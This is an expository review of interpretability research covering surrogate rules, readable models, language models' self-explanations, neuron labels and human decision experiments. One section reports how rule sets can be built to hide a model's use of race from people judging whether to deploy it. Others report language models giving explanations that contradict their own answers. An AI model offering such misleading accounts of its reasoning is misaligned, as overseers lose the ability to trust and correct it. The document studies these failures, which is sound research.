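A self-employed applicant would learn more about their chances by tossing a coin than by reading this tree.

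The extraction method makes such a gap more likely because it multiplies each branch's impurity by the share of applicants who reach it. Even a question that perfectly separated approvals from refusals among the self-employed would lower the total impurity by at most 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the question about missed payments. A tree limited to a few questions will usually use them on larger groups.

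Fidelity can also be high because one answer is very common. If the network approves 95% of applicants, a tree that approves everybody has 95% fidelity but gives no information about why anyone is refused. A fidelity score also applies only to the kind of cases tested. The wine tree, for example, matched its network on most test cases but was often a poor guide to where the network's answer would change.

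### A biased model behind a respectable rule

A rule can match a model's output on every case in the data and still give the wrong reasons for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two measurements that are always equal. If the model uses one and the rule uses the other, their outputs always match. But if the model uses a measurement it should not, such as a stand-in for race, the rule does not show this.

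Real measurements are rarely equal, but a model can often work out a person's race or gender roughly from other facts. For that situation, Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a limit on how often the best rule without the forbidden facts disagrees with the biased model:

```
disagreement  ≤  e + 2r + a
```

Here e is how often the best rule of any kind disagrees with the biased model, and r is how often the best complex model that doesn't use the forbidden facts disagrees with it. The fidelity lost by also keeping those facts out of the rule that describes this second model is a. If e is 1% and r and a are 0.5% each, a rule that never mentions race can agree at least 97.5% of the time with a model that relies on race.

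They then tested whether such rules mislead people, using bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant must wait for trial in jail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

The researchers built a model that used the unwanted facts, race and gender, and neither of the wanted ones. They made it a rule set so that some students could read the model itself. One rule classifies a Black man as risky if he doesn't pay rent. For defendants who are not Black, no rule uses rent or gender.

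The researchers also produced three rule sets that imitate this model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the imitations, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
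| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, and 9.1% is probably one person in eleven. But a gap as wide as 9% against 88% would very rarely occur by chance. The students' written reasons confirm that they mostly looked for race and gender. They reached the wrong verdict even though the researchers had warned them that the rules showed only correlations.

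These students may have read their rules correctly, unlike the people who missed faults in the capture-the-flag specifications. The fault was in the model and did not appear in the rules, so reading them more carefully would not have exposed it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani chose which facts the imitations mentioned, so their study shows how a company could deliberately hide a bias, not how often ordinary extraction hides one by accident. They also let six other students explore the model with a tool that could, for example, give separate rules for each race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that the tool works, and it can only help people who know what to ask.

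### The case for running the rule itself

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should not depend on surrogates. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because if a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If one explanation in ten is wrong and readers don't know which, they can't rely on any of them, or on the model. She recommends using a readable model from the start.

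Surrogates can also suggest that a model depends on a factor it may not use. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that the simple model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules had the opposite flaw, leaving out race when the model did use it.

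COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these facts, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Bastani and colleagues say that using one often sacrifices accuracy, and Lakkaraju and Bastani say that complex models typically perform better. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by understanding its results and correcting the data. For this kind of data, a bank or court can find out whether a readable model is less accurate by training both kinds and comparing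 them.

Readable rules are harder to write for images and language. Nobody has written a rule list that can hold a conversation. Rudin grants that neural networks have a large advantage with images, though some forms of interpretability can be built into them without losing accuracy.

The argument that explanations must be wrong shows only that a surrogate differs from the model somewhere, not that the difference is large or matters to anyone. A surrogate for the bank's network might be wrong only for applicants under 18, who can't get a loan anyway. But finding its errors requires running both models on many cases, including plenty from small groups, which an applicant with a printed tree can't do.

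If a system runs the readable rule itself, the rule describes exactly what the system does, but people still have to understand it. The capture-the-flag specifications and the Stanford students' rule list were not surrogates for another model, yet people got them wrong more often than right. Rudin's three-rule list should be much easier to understand because there are so few rules to remember.

### Language models' accounts of their own answers

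People can't run a rule in place of a language model, but they can ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply is usually fluent and sensible, but it may not be true of the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related questions, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability.

If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, its explanation was misleading. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

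Chen and colleagues measured the precision of explanations:

```
precision = (related questions where the prediction matches the model's answer)
            / (related questions that the explanation settles)
```

People used the explanations to predict the model's answers to yes-or-no questions of fact, with a precision of about 80%. GPT-4 made the predictions on a second task, about which of two replies readers would prefer, with a precision of 89%. Guessing would give 50% on both. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people or GPT-4 would predict without an explanation, so we can't tell from these figures how much the explanations helped. They also found almost no correlation (0.02) between precision and how plausible people found an explanation, so readers can't identify the accurate explanations by how convincing they are.

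Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a verdict and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the verdict on a similar case that differed in one or two facts, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated:

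```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
       / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Some models give different answers to the same question on different runs, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging explanations from a single run. But Mayne and colleagues estimate that even with this randomness, gains of 78% and 91% were possible for two of the models, compared with actual gains of about 35%.

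Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### What helps the predictor

These gains don't necessarily mean that models know why they gave an answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the average gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 36% to 32%. The researchers take this drop as evidence of self-knowledge, but most of the gain came from reasons another capable model could give.

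Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of self-knowledge in two small models. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour and the other's, and each predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from models without special training, whereas this study tested yes-or-no predictions from small models trained for the task, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

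Fluent English adds little by itself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to further questions about the same passages. Averaged over the three models, each kind of explanation changed the percentage of exactly correct predictions by this much:

| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
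| --- | --- |
| The most influential word or phrase in the passage | −0.3 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten in fluent English | +2 |
| The model's reasons, written after its answer | +4 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | +14 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | +22 |

The fluent version may have done badly because a short paraphrase loses details. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of the information it gave was about the passage. The Llama model's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points on Llama's own answers, but also by 18 points on the other two models' answers.

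In all three of these 2026 studies, language models made the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by the same two researchers, instead asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4's explanations helped them very little. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a right prediction to a wrong one.

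Language models that did the same task gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model. Part of that gain may come from the scoring. The weaker predictor started as low as 41% on one type of question, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it could decline to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the model predictor and the people agreed only about 60% of the time, so a gain for a model is weak evidence that people would gain too.

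### Labels for the parts of a language model

Researchers also write English labels for what goes on inside a language model. Each neuron in the model's network produces a number, called its activation, for every word or piece of a word the model reads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might be labeled "mentions being surprised or shocked".

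*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual way to produce such labels. A program collects texts that activate a feature to different degrees, and a language model reads them and writes a short description. To test the description, a language model uses it to predict where in a new text the feature will be active. This is forward simulation of one small part of the model being explained, again done by a model.

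The early labels described neurons poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They checked whether each neuron was active for all the texts its label covered and no others, and whether it affected the model's processing as the label implied. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the implied effect.

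In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Claude 3 Opus wrote labels for 100 random features and 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, another older model. It then used the labels to predict their activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. Neurons are hard to label partly because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, while most methods give it a single description, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

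A good label predicts when a feature is active, but a user wants to know what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether labels help with that. In one of their cases, the language model Gemma read a short piece of code in which the function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which suggests that the original names had misled it.

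The researchers collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Claude was always given the original conversation. In some versions of the test, it could also look up the labels of the most active features, or use one of two other tools that describe activations in English. None of the three tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

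The descriptions usually mentioned both what the researchers would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For one tool, another language model found that the descriptions explicitly said the first caused the second in only 0.6% of the cases where the change affected the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools have helped when researchers first trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The word stands out in the descriptions because nobody has mentioned it in the conversation. Gemma's mistake did not stand out in this way because the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt.

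## Do readable rules improve people's decisions, or only their confidence?

Short rules written for people to follow have improved their decisions in several experiments. But a longer rule made some learners perform worse, and people often accept bad advice more readily when it comes with a reason. How much people like a rule does not reliably predict whether it helps them.

Most of the tests so far measured whether people understood a rule or could predict the output of the model behind it. A manager or a doctor may care more about making good decisions, and a rule can help them do that even if it reveals very little about the model.

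### A rule that students could not find for themselves

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires a program to teach its rule to a person, who must then do better than someone who has only studied the data. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first experiment to show a program meeting this criterion, thirty years after Michie proposed it.

The program had learned what a grandparent is. The rule has four lines in the programming language Prolog, and this is the first:

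```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". The line means that X is p to Y if X is the father of some Z, and Z is the father of Y. The other three lines cover the remaining combinations of mothers and fathers. To stop people from recognising the rule, the researchers disguised the family as an invented branch of chemistry, replacing the names with codes and "grandparent" with "exothermic".

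The 43 participants were cognitive science students who knew Prolog and logic well. Twenty-two first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading the learned rules, they scored 5.2 on an equivalent test.

Some of that gain could have come from practice. But the remaining 21 students, who did an unrelated task first and then read the rules without having tried to find them, scored 4.3. That is 2.6 points more than the students who had seen only examples, a large effect of just over one standard deviation.

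The score of 1.8 probably understates what people can do with examples alone. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points. Students must have either declined to guess or shared a wrong idea of the rule. The experiment also defined the right answer as whatever the rule gave, whereas a doctor who follows a learned rule perfectly will repeat all its mistakes.

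In the paper's other experiment, 78 students read rules for four family relationships, and those who could name a relationship answered more questions about it correctly. The widest gap was for "ancestor", whose rule refers to itself. Students who recognised it scored 5.8 out of 7, while those who gave a wrong name scored 3.1. But asking students to think of a name before they answered did not improve their scores, so recognising the relationship may have resulted from understanding the rule rather than caused it.

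### One line of advice for a kitchen

In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tested much shorter rules on many more people. Players of an online game managed a kitchen that had to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, workers had to chop the meat, cook it and then plate it. The chef was good at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server was the opposite, and the sous-chef was average at everything. Players often had to choose between giving a worker a job they were bad at and leaving them idle until a more suitable job came up.

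A program first learned to play the game perfectly. It then went through records of people's games and gave each possible one-line tip a score:

```
score = average over games of the sum over steps of
        Q(s, action with the tip) − Q(s, action the player took)
```

Here s is the situation at one step, and Q(s, a) is how well the game would go if the player took action a there and played perfectly afterwards. A tip therefore gets a high score only if it corrects mistakes that waste a lot of players' time. The calculation assumes that a player who follows the tip will face much the same situations as one who doesn't, which the researchers found to be roughly true.

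The researchers compared the learned tip with two others. One came from a cruder program that tried to match what the perfect player did most often, whether or not it mattered. The other was the tip experienced players most often chose from a list when asked what would help future players.

The main experiment had 2,328 players, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of these, 1,011 played two rounds with a full staff and then four rounds without the chef. Here is how many of them played perfectly in the last round:

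| Tip for the rounds without the chef | Who chose it | Perfect play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server should cook twice | Program that weighed the cost of mistakes | 19% |
| Server should cook once | Experienced players | under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | Cruder program | under 1% |
| No tip | | under 1% |

Players with the learned tip finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, significantly fewer than each of the other groups. Perfect play takes 34. The test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations over players with no tip. Players with no tip needed four rounds to reach the level that those with the learned tip reached in one.

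The other 1,317 players had a full staff throughout, which made the game easier. The learned tip, "Chef should never plate", raised the share who played perfectly in the last round from 24% to 35%.

Without the chef, players who got the cruder program's tip did worse than players who got no tip, although the tip was just as short and perfect players do follow it. The tip was about plating, which comes at the end, when there is little time left to save, and the bottleneck was cooking.

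Many players ignored the learned tip at first. The server cooks slowly, and they had just spent two rounds learning not to have the server cook. Over the four rounds, the share who followed the tip more than doubled. One player wrote that the tip had seemed counterintuitive, "so I tried it and came out ahead".

Players given this tip also did more of the other things that perfect play requires, such as having the server chop once, without being told to. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the players combined the tip with their own experience. Some of this improvement may follow from having two workers and twelve jobs, since a server who is busy cooking leaves more of the plating to the sous-chef.

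Players learned very little about the program from the tip. Nobody could use "Server should cook twice" to predict the program's next move. The tip worked because it addressed one serious mistake that most players were making.

### Longer instructions

Falk Lieder's research group has tested longer rules for planning. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) describes a program that turns learned planning strategies into flowcharts. People who had the flowcharts planned better in three kinds of task.

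But the flowcharts were tedious to follow. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) found in *Boosting Human Decision-Making with AI-Generated Decision Aids* that people understood step-by-step instructions in English more easily. They then used a program to write such instructions, which helped people choose a mortgage and plan a road trip. So a rule longer than one line can still help, at least if its steps are in the order a person will use them.

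Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, also describe decision trees and rule lists as better decision aids than a neural network, but they didn't test anyone's decisions. Fifteen people looked at a tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network for balancing a pole on a moving cart, and worked out what each would do in five situations, a test of forward simulation. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. The paper reports times and ratings but not how many predictions were right.

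The same paper shows why a rule that is easy to follow may still be bad advice. The researchers trained trees whose questions had gradual answers based on several measurements at once, then converted them into ordinary, readable trees. On the cart, the readable tree scored 499.5 points out of 500, almost as many as the original. On a simulated moon landing, the average score fell from 98 to −88 after the conversion, so a person who followed that readable tree perfectly would land badly.

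### When an explanation made players worse

Muggleton and Schmid later helped run a study in which a learned rule did harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board was a map of three islands with three territories each. A player won by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

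A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. They depend on "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In ordinary noughts and crosses, the two longer rules are roughly:

- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that once your opponent has blocked it, you can win in two moves.

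The first rule works because an opponent can block only one pair at a time. The second rule includes the first, so a player has to imagine a move, the opponent's reply, and then a position where the first rule applies.

The researchers analysed 58 of their 90 online participants, leaving out those with unusually high or low starting scores. Everyone practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves and then seeing which was right. Half the participants also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on the learned rules.

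On new positions, people who had seen explanations did better than the others at winning in two moves (p = 0.028) and about the same at winning in one. They got worse at winning in three moves after the explanations (p = 0.005). Only the three-move result would survive a strict correction for testing three kinds of position, so the evidence of harm is slightly stronger than the evidence of benefit.

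Ai and colleagues suggest that a rule has to meet two conditions to help. Applying it must take less effort than solving the problem without it, which was not true of the rule for winning in one move. It must also be simple enough to learn. They measure this by counting how many different rules of the same size a learner could confuse it with:

```
possible rules = mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

Each clause in a rule is built from a template, and the number of possible rules grows quickly as clauses are added. With four templates, at most two conditions per clause and two basic concepts (making a move and counting pairs), there are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and 34 billion with seven. The researchers estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that online participants could manage two clauses and students four, but the rule for winning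 in three moves has seven.

The researchers estimated those limits from the same experiment, so it can't confirm them. Other explanations are also possible. For example, people who had just learned to look for two pairs may have tried to make two pairs in positions that called for one.

Few people could state the rules afterwards. The researchers asked 30 other online participants to describe their strategies, and nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves. For winning in two moves, 2 of the 37 descriptions from people who had seen explanations were good, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. If the explanations did improve people's play, they seem to have done so even though most people couldn't put the rule into words.

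Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Most of the adults could already play well, so they had little to gain. The researchers think the middle-school pupils in one trial were overwhelmed by the amount of information.

### Advice that comes with a reason

In the kitchen and the island game, people received the rule itself as advice. Many real systems instead recommend a decision and show a rule to justify it, so the person has to decide when to overrule the system.

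Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating XAI* with a system that advised on insulin doses for diabetes. Some people saw a rule that explained the advice, some saw examples of similar cases, and some saw only the advice. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than the advice alone.

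Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found a related problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used a weighted sum, and only some of them could see the weights. Those who saw a formula with just two features were better at predicting the model's estimates. Yet people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This is only indirect evidence about if-then rules, but it is the reverse of what happened in the kitchen, where people made better decisions without being able to predict the program.

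A rule can accurately describe why a model made a decision without showing that the decision is wrong. Suppose the bank's model approves an applicant with no income who missed a payment, and shows a loan officer the rule "If the applicant missed a payment and has a guarantor, approve." The officer can confirm that the applicant fits the rule. To reject the advice, they have to think of something the rule doesn't mention, such as how the applicant will repay the loan.

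### The rules people like

People's opinions don't reliably separate good rules from bad ones. In the kitchen without a chef, players rated "Server should cook once" more favourably than "Server should cook twice" and followed it more often. The "cook once" tip was better than no tip, but following it ruled out perfect play. Players with no tip also tended to have the server cook once, so the tip mostly matched what they already believed. In the capture-the-flag test, people tended to prefer English specifications but weren't measurably better at judging them.

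Researchers often assume that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this in online experiments with 390 participants. In the first, people saw pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that applied to similar numbers of cases, and said which was more plausible. The rules were about mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and films.

People tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37) or cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for rules about accidents or films.

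In the mushroom data, the rule that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul is right about 2,160 mushrooms and wrong about none. A longer rule, which requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring, and a silky stalk above the ring, is right about 2,192 and also wrong about none. A person would classify mushrooms much faster with the first rule, though the second seems more thorough.

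Some participants may have misread "and". In ordinary English, "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other. In a second experiment, the researchers added questions to the entry quiz to check whether people understood that "and" requires both conditions to hold. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities, and from 13% to 44% for those about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

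Adding detail to a claim can also make it seem more likely, when it should make it seem less likely. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare their results with a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

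In a third experiment, people also saw each rule's record. One rule predicted bad ratings for films in English and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another predicted bad ratings for English films released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The second percentage is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 66%, compared with 49% to 55% for the first. Across the pairs of rules, people favoured those with a higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films behind the percentage made no significant difference. A manager who chose rules this way could easily pick one that had done well by luck.

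These experiments measured only how plausible people found the rules. Under the instructions, participants didn't have to check whether the rules were correct. The results show that a company can't find the most useful rule by asking people which one sounds right, but they don't show that longer rules lead to worse decisions.

### Reading in what isn't there

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in Britain explanations of a model that predicted a patient's risk of a chronic disease from facts such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). Each explanation came with the profile of an anonymous patient from a real diabetes dataset. About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a weighted sum.

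Everyone saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, one bar chart showed how important each fact was to the model overall. People could tell from it whether glucose was the most important fact, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of the effect.

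Here is how often people were right. Three of the figures in the last column are estimates calculated from the study's statistical model:

| Explanation | Statements it settled | Statements it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chart of each fact's importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of how two facts change the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| A change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
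| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than that on statements the explanation left open, so they tended to see an answer that wasn't there. They most often over-interpreted the two explanations they understood best.

On statements that the explanation left open, people who gave a wrong answer about the importance chart were significantly more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't tell. The same was true for the model itself, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.03). The difference was not significant for the other two explanations.

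Of the eight explanations, only the decision tree, which 99 people saw, was a readable rule in the sense used here. But people can easily make the mistake with rules too. Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant, "You would have been approved with a guarantor." The applicant may conclude that the bank cares most about having a guarantor. That doesn't follow, and with this bank a clean payment record would have worked just as well.

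Two experiments from 2026 also found higher confidence with little or no benefit. Hong and Roth tested GPT-4's explanations, and Kaufman and colleagues tested incomplete comments on code. Neither study repeats the kitchen or island experiments, whose main results still need replication with other tasks.

### What the helpful rules had in common

The kitchen tip was short, people were supposed to follow it, and they soon saw whether it worked. The other results don't clearly support the conclusion that any rule with these three features will help.

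Feedback was neither necessary nor sufficient for rules to help people. Muggleton and colleagues describe no feedback on the students' answers, yet the rules helped a great deal. In the island game, people saw the right move after every practice question, but the explanation for winning in three moves still did harm. Brevity wasn't sufficient either, since the four-word "Sous-chef should plate twice" made players slower.

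What people were getting wrong explains these results better. The grandparent rule gave students something that only one in 22 had found alone, and the best kitchen tip corrected a serious mistake that nearly everyone made. The rules for noughts and crosses covered what most adults already knew, and the cruder kitchen tip drew attention to something that hardly mattered. So a rule can help only if it changes decisions that matter and people can carry it out. The long rule in the island game seems to have failed because people couldn't carry it out.

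On this account, feedback helps only by persuading people to keep using good advice that seems wrong. The kitchen experiment suggests this but doesn't prove it, because every player could see how long each round took. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same tip and hiding the results from one group.

The answer would matter most where results are slow or incomplete. A player in the kitchen game who doubts a tip can try it in the next round. A judge who follows a bail rule may wait months to learn whether a released defendant returns to court, and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done, so the judge has little to go on except whether the rule sounds right.

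## Can interpretability be measured without testing people?

Researchers can only partly measure interpretability without testing people. Simple measures such as the number of rules can indicate roughly how long people will take to read a model, but they are a poor guide to whether people will notice its faults. Researchers still rely heavily on such measures, and few test their claims on people.

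### How few papers report a test

Siu and colleagues' survey covered a small field, temporal logic, and found that none of 25 papers had tested their claims on outside readers. Siu later helped with a much larger count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

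The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search counted a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" followed closely by one of a few other words, such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not one of those words, so the search would miss Slack and colleagues' comparison of trees and weighted sums, whose abstract mentions "a user study with 1000 participants" but contains none of the required phrases.

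In response to doubts about their search, Suh and colleagues say that even if they had undercounted tenfold, only 7% of papers would have tested on users. But an earlier survey they cite, by Nauta and others, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had.

Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked people little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Some papers that tested nobody argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

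### Measuring the model instead

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure properties of the model instead. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) lists the number of rules, the depth of a tree and the number of non-zero weights as common measures of interpretability.

Slack and colleagues instead count the operations a computer performs to reach an output for one case. In a decision tree, each question takes three: looking up a value, checking whether the path ends here, and choosing a branch. In their example, a case that passes through five questions takes 17 operations and one that passes through ten takes 32, which fits the formula

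```
operations = 3 × (questions on the path) + 2
```

The bank's loan tree has four leaves, meaning points where the tree gives an answer. Every applicant passes through two questions, so every decision takes 8 operations. The second bank's tree, which asks about the guarantor, then income, then missed payments, also has four leaves, but its paths differ in length:

| | Loan tree | Second bank's tree |
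| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves | 4 | 4 |
| Questions per applicant | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Operations per applicant | 8 | 5, 8 or 11 |

The two trees have the same number of leaves. The second requires fewer operations for applicants with a guarantor, but more for those who have no guarantor and earn at least 30,000.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses running time and memory as proxies for interpretability. It studies policies, which are models that choose an action at each step of a task such as a game. The time a policy takes to choose one action represents the effort of following a single decision, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. These two measures correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability.

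A program can hide a large model behind one short command, so Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy as plain Python with each step written out. Without this, policies of the same type got almost the same score even when one had far more parameters than another. Written in a similar way, as the body of a Python function, the loan tree is:

```
if missed:
    if guarantor:
        return "approve"
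    return "refuse"
if income >= 30000:
    return "approve"
return "refuse"
```

This text takes up 131 bytes. If we rename the three facts a, b and c, and return 1 and 0 instead of "approve" and "refuse", it shrinks to 83 bytes. By this measure the program is over a third easier to read, although a reader can no longer tell that it is about loans. Kohler and colleagues' printed example uses generic names such as s[0], so differences in naming probably don't distort their comparisons. But their measure can't be used to assess how much good names help.

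Running time has a different weakness, in that it doesn't reflect how hard each operation is for a person. A processor multiplies 30.83 by 0.047 almost as quickly as it checks which number is larger, but a person takes much longer to multiply them. Slack and colleagues' count has the same problem because it counts each as one operation.

Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 small policies that imitate neural networks on tasks such as landing a spacecraft and playing Pong, then applied their measures to them. Trees scored as more interpretable than neural networks when measured by running time, but some networks scored better than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The researchers take these results as support for their method, because earlier user studies had found trees easier to understand than equations, and Lipton had argued that a compact network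 could be easier to understand than a very deep tree. But Lipton did not test his argument with an experiment, and Kohler and colleagues did not ask anyone to read their policies.

### What happens when people read the models

The most direct test of leaf counts supports them as a measure of how hard a decision tree looks. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), 69 data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists answered questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. Fifty-two of them completed every task, including rating how hard 11 trees were to understand. The average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with the depth of the tree.

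The number of leaves was much less use for predicting mistakes. Trees with more leaves took longer to use, at least when the question wasn't trivial, but the structure of the tree had only a limited effect on whether people answered correctly. The type of question mattered more:

| Task | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Classify an animal | 98% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96% |
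| Say which facts must change to reach another class | 88% |
| Find the unusual property in a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 73% |

Tree size can't explain most of these differences, because all the trees had only 3 to 11 leaves. The last task was the only one that required people to look through most of the tree. Experts got 89% of its questions right and students got 64%, so a single score for the tree would be wrong for at least one of the two groups.

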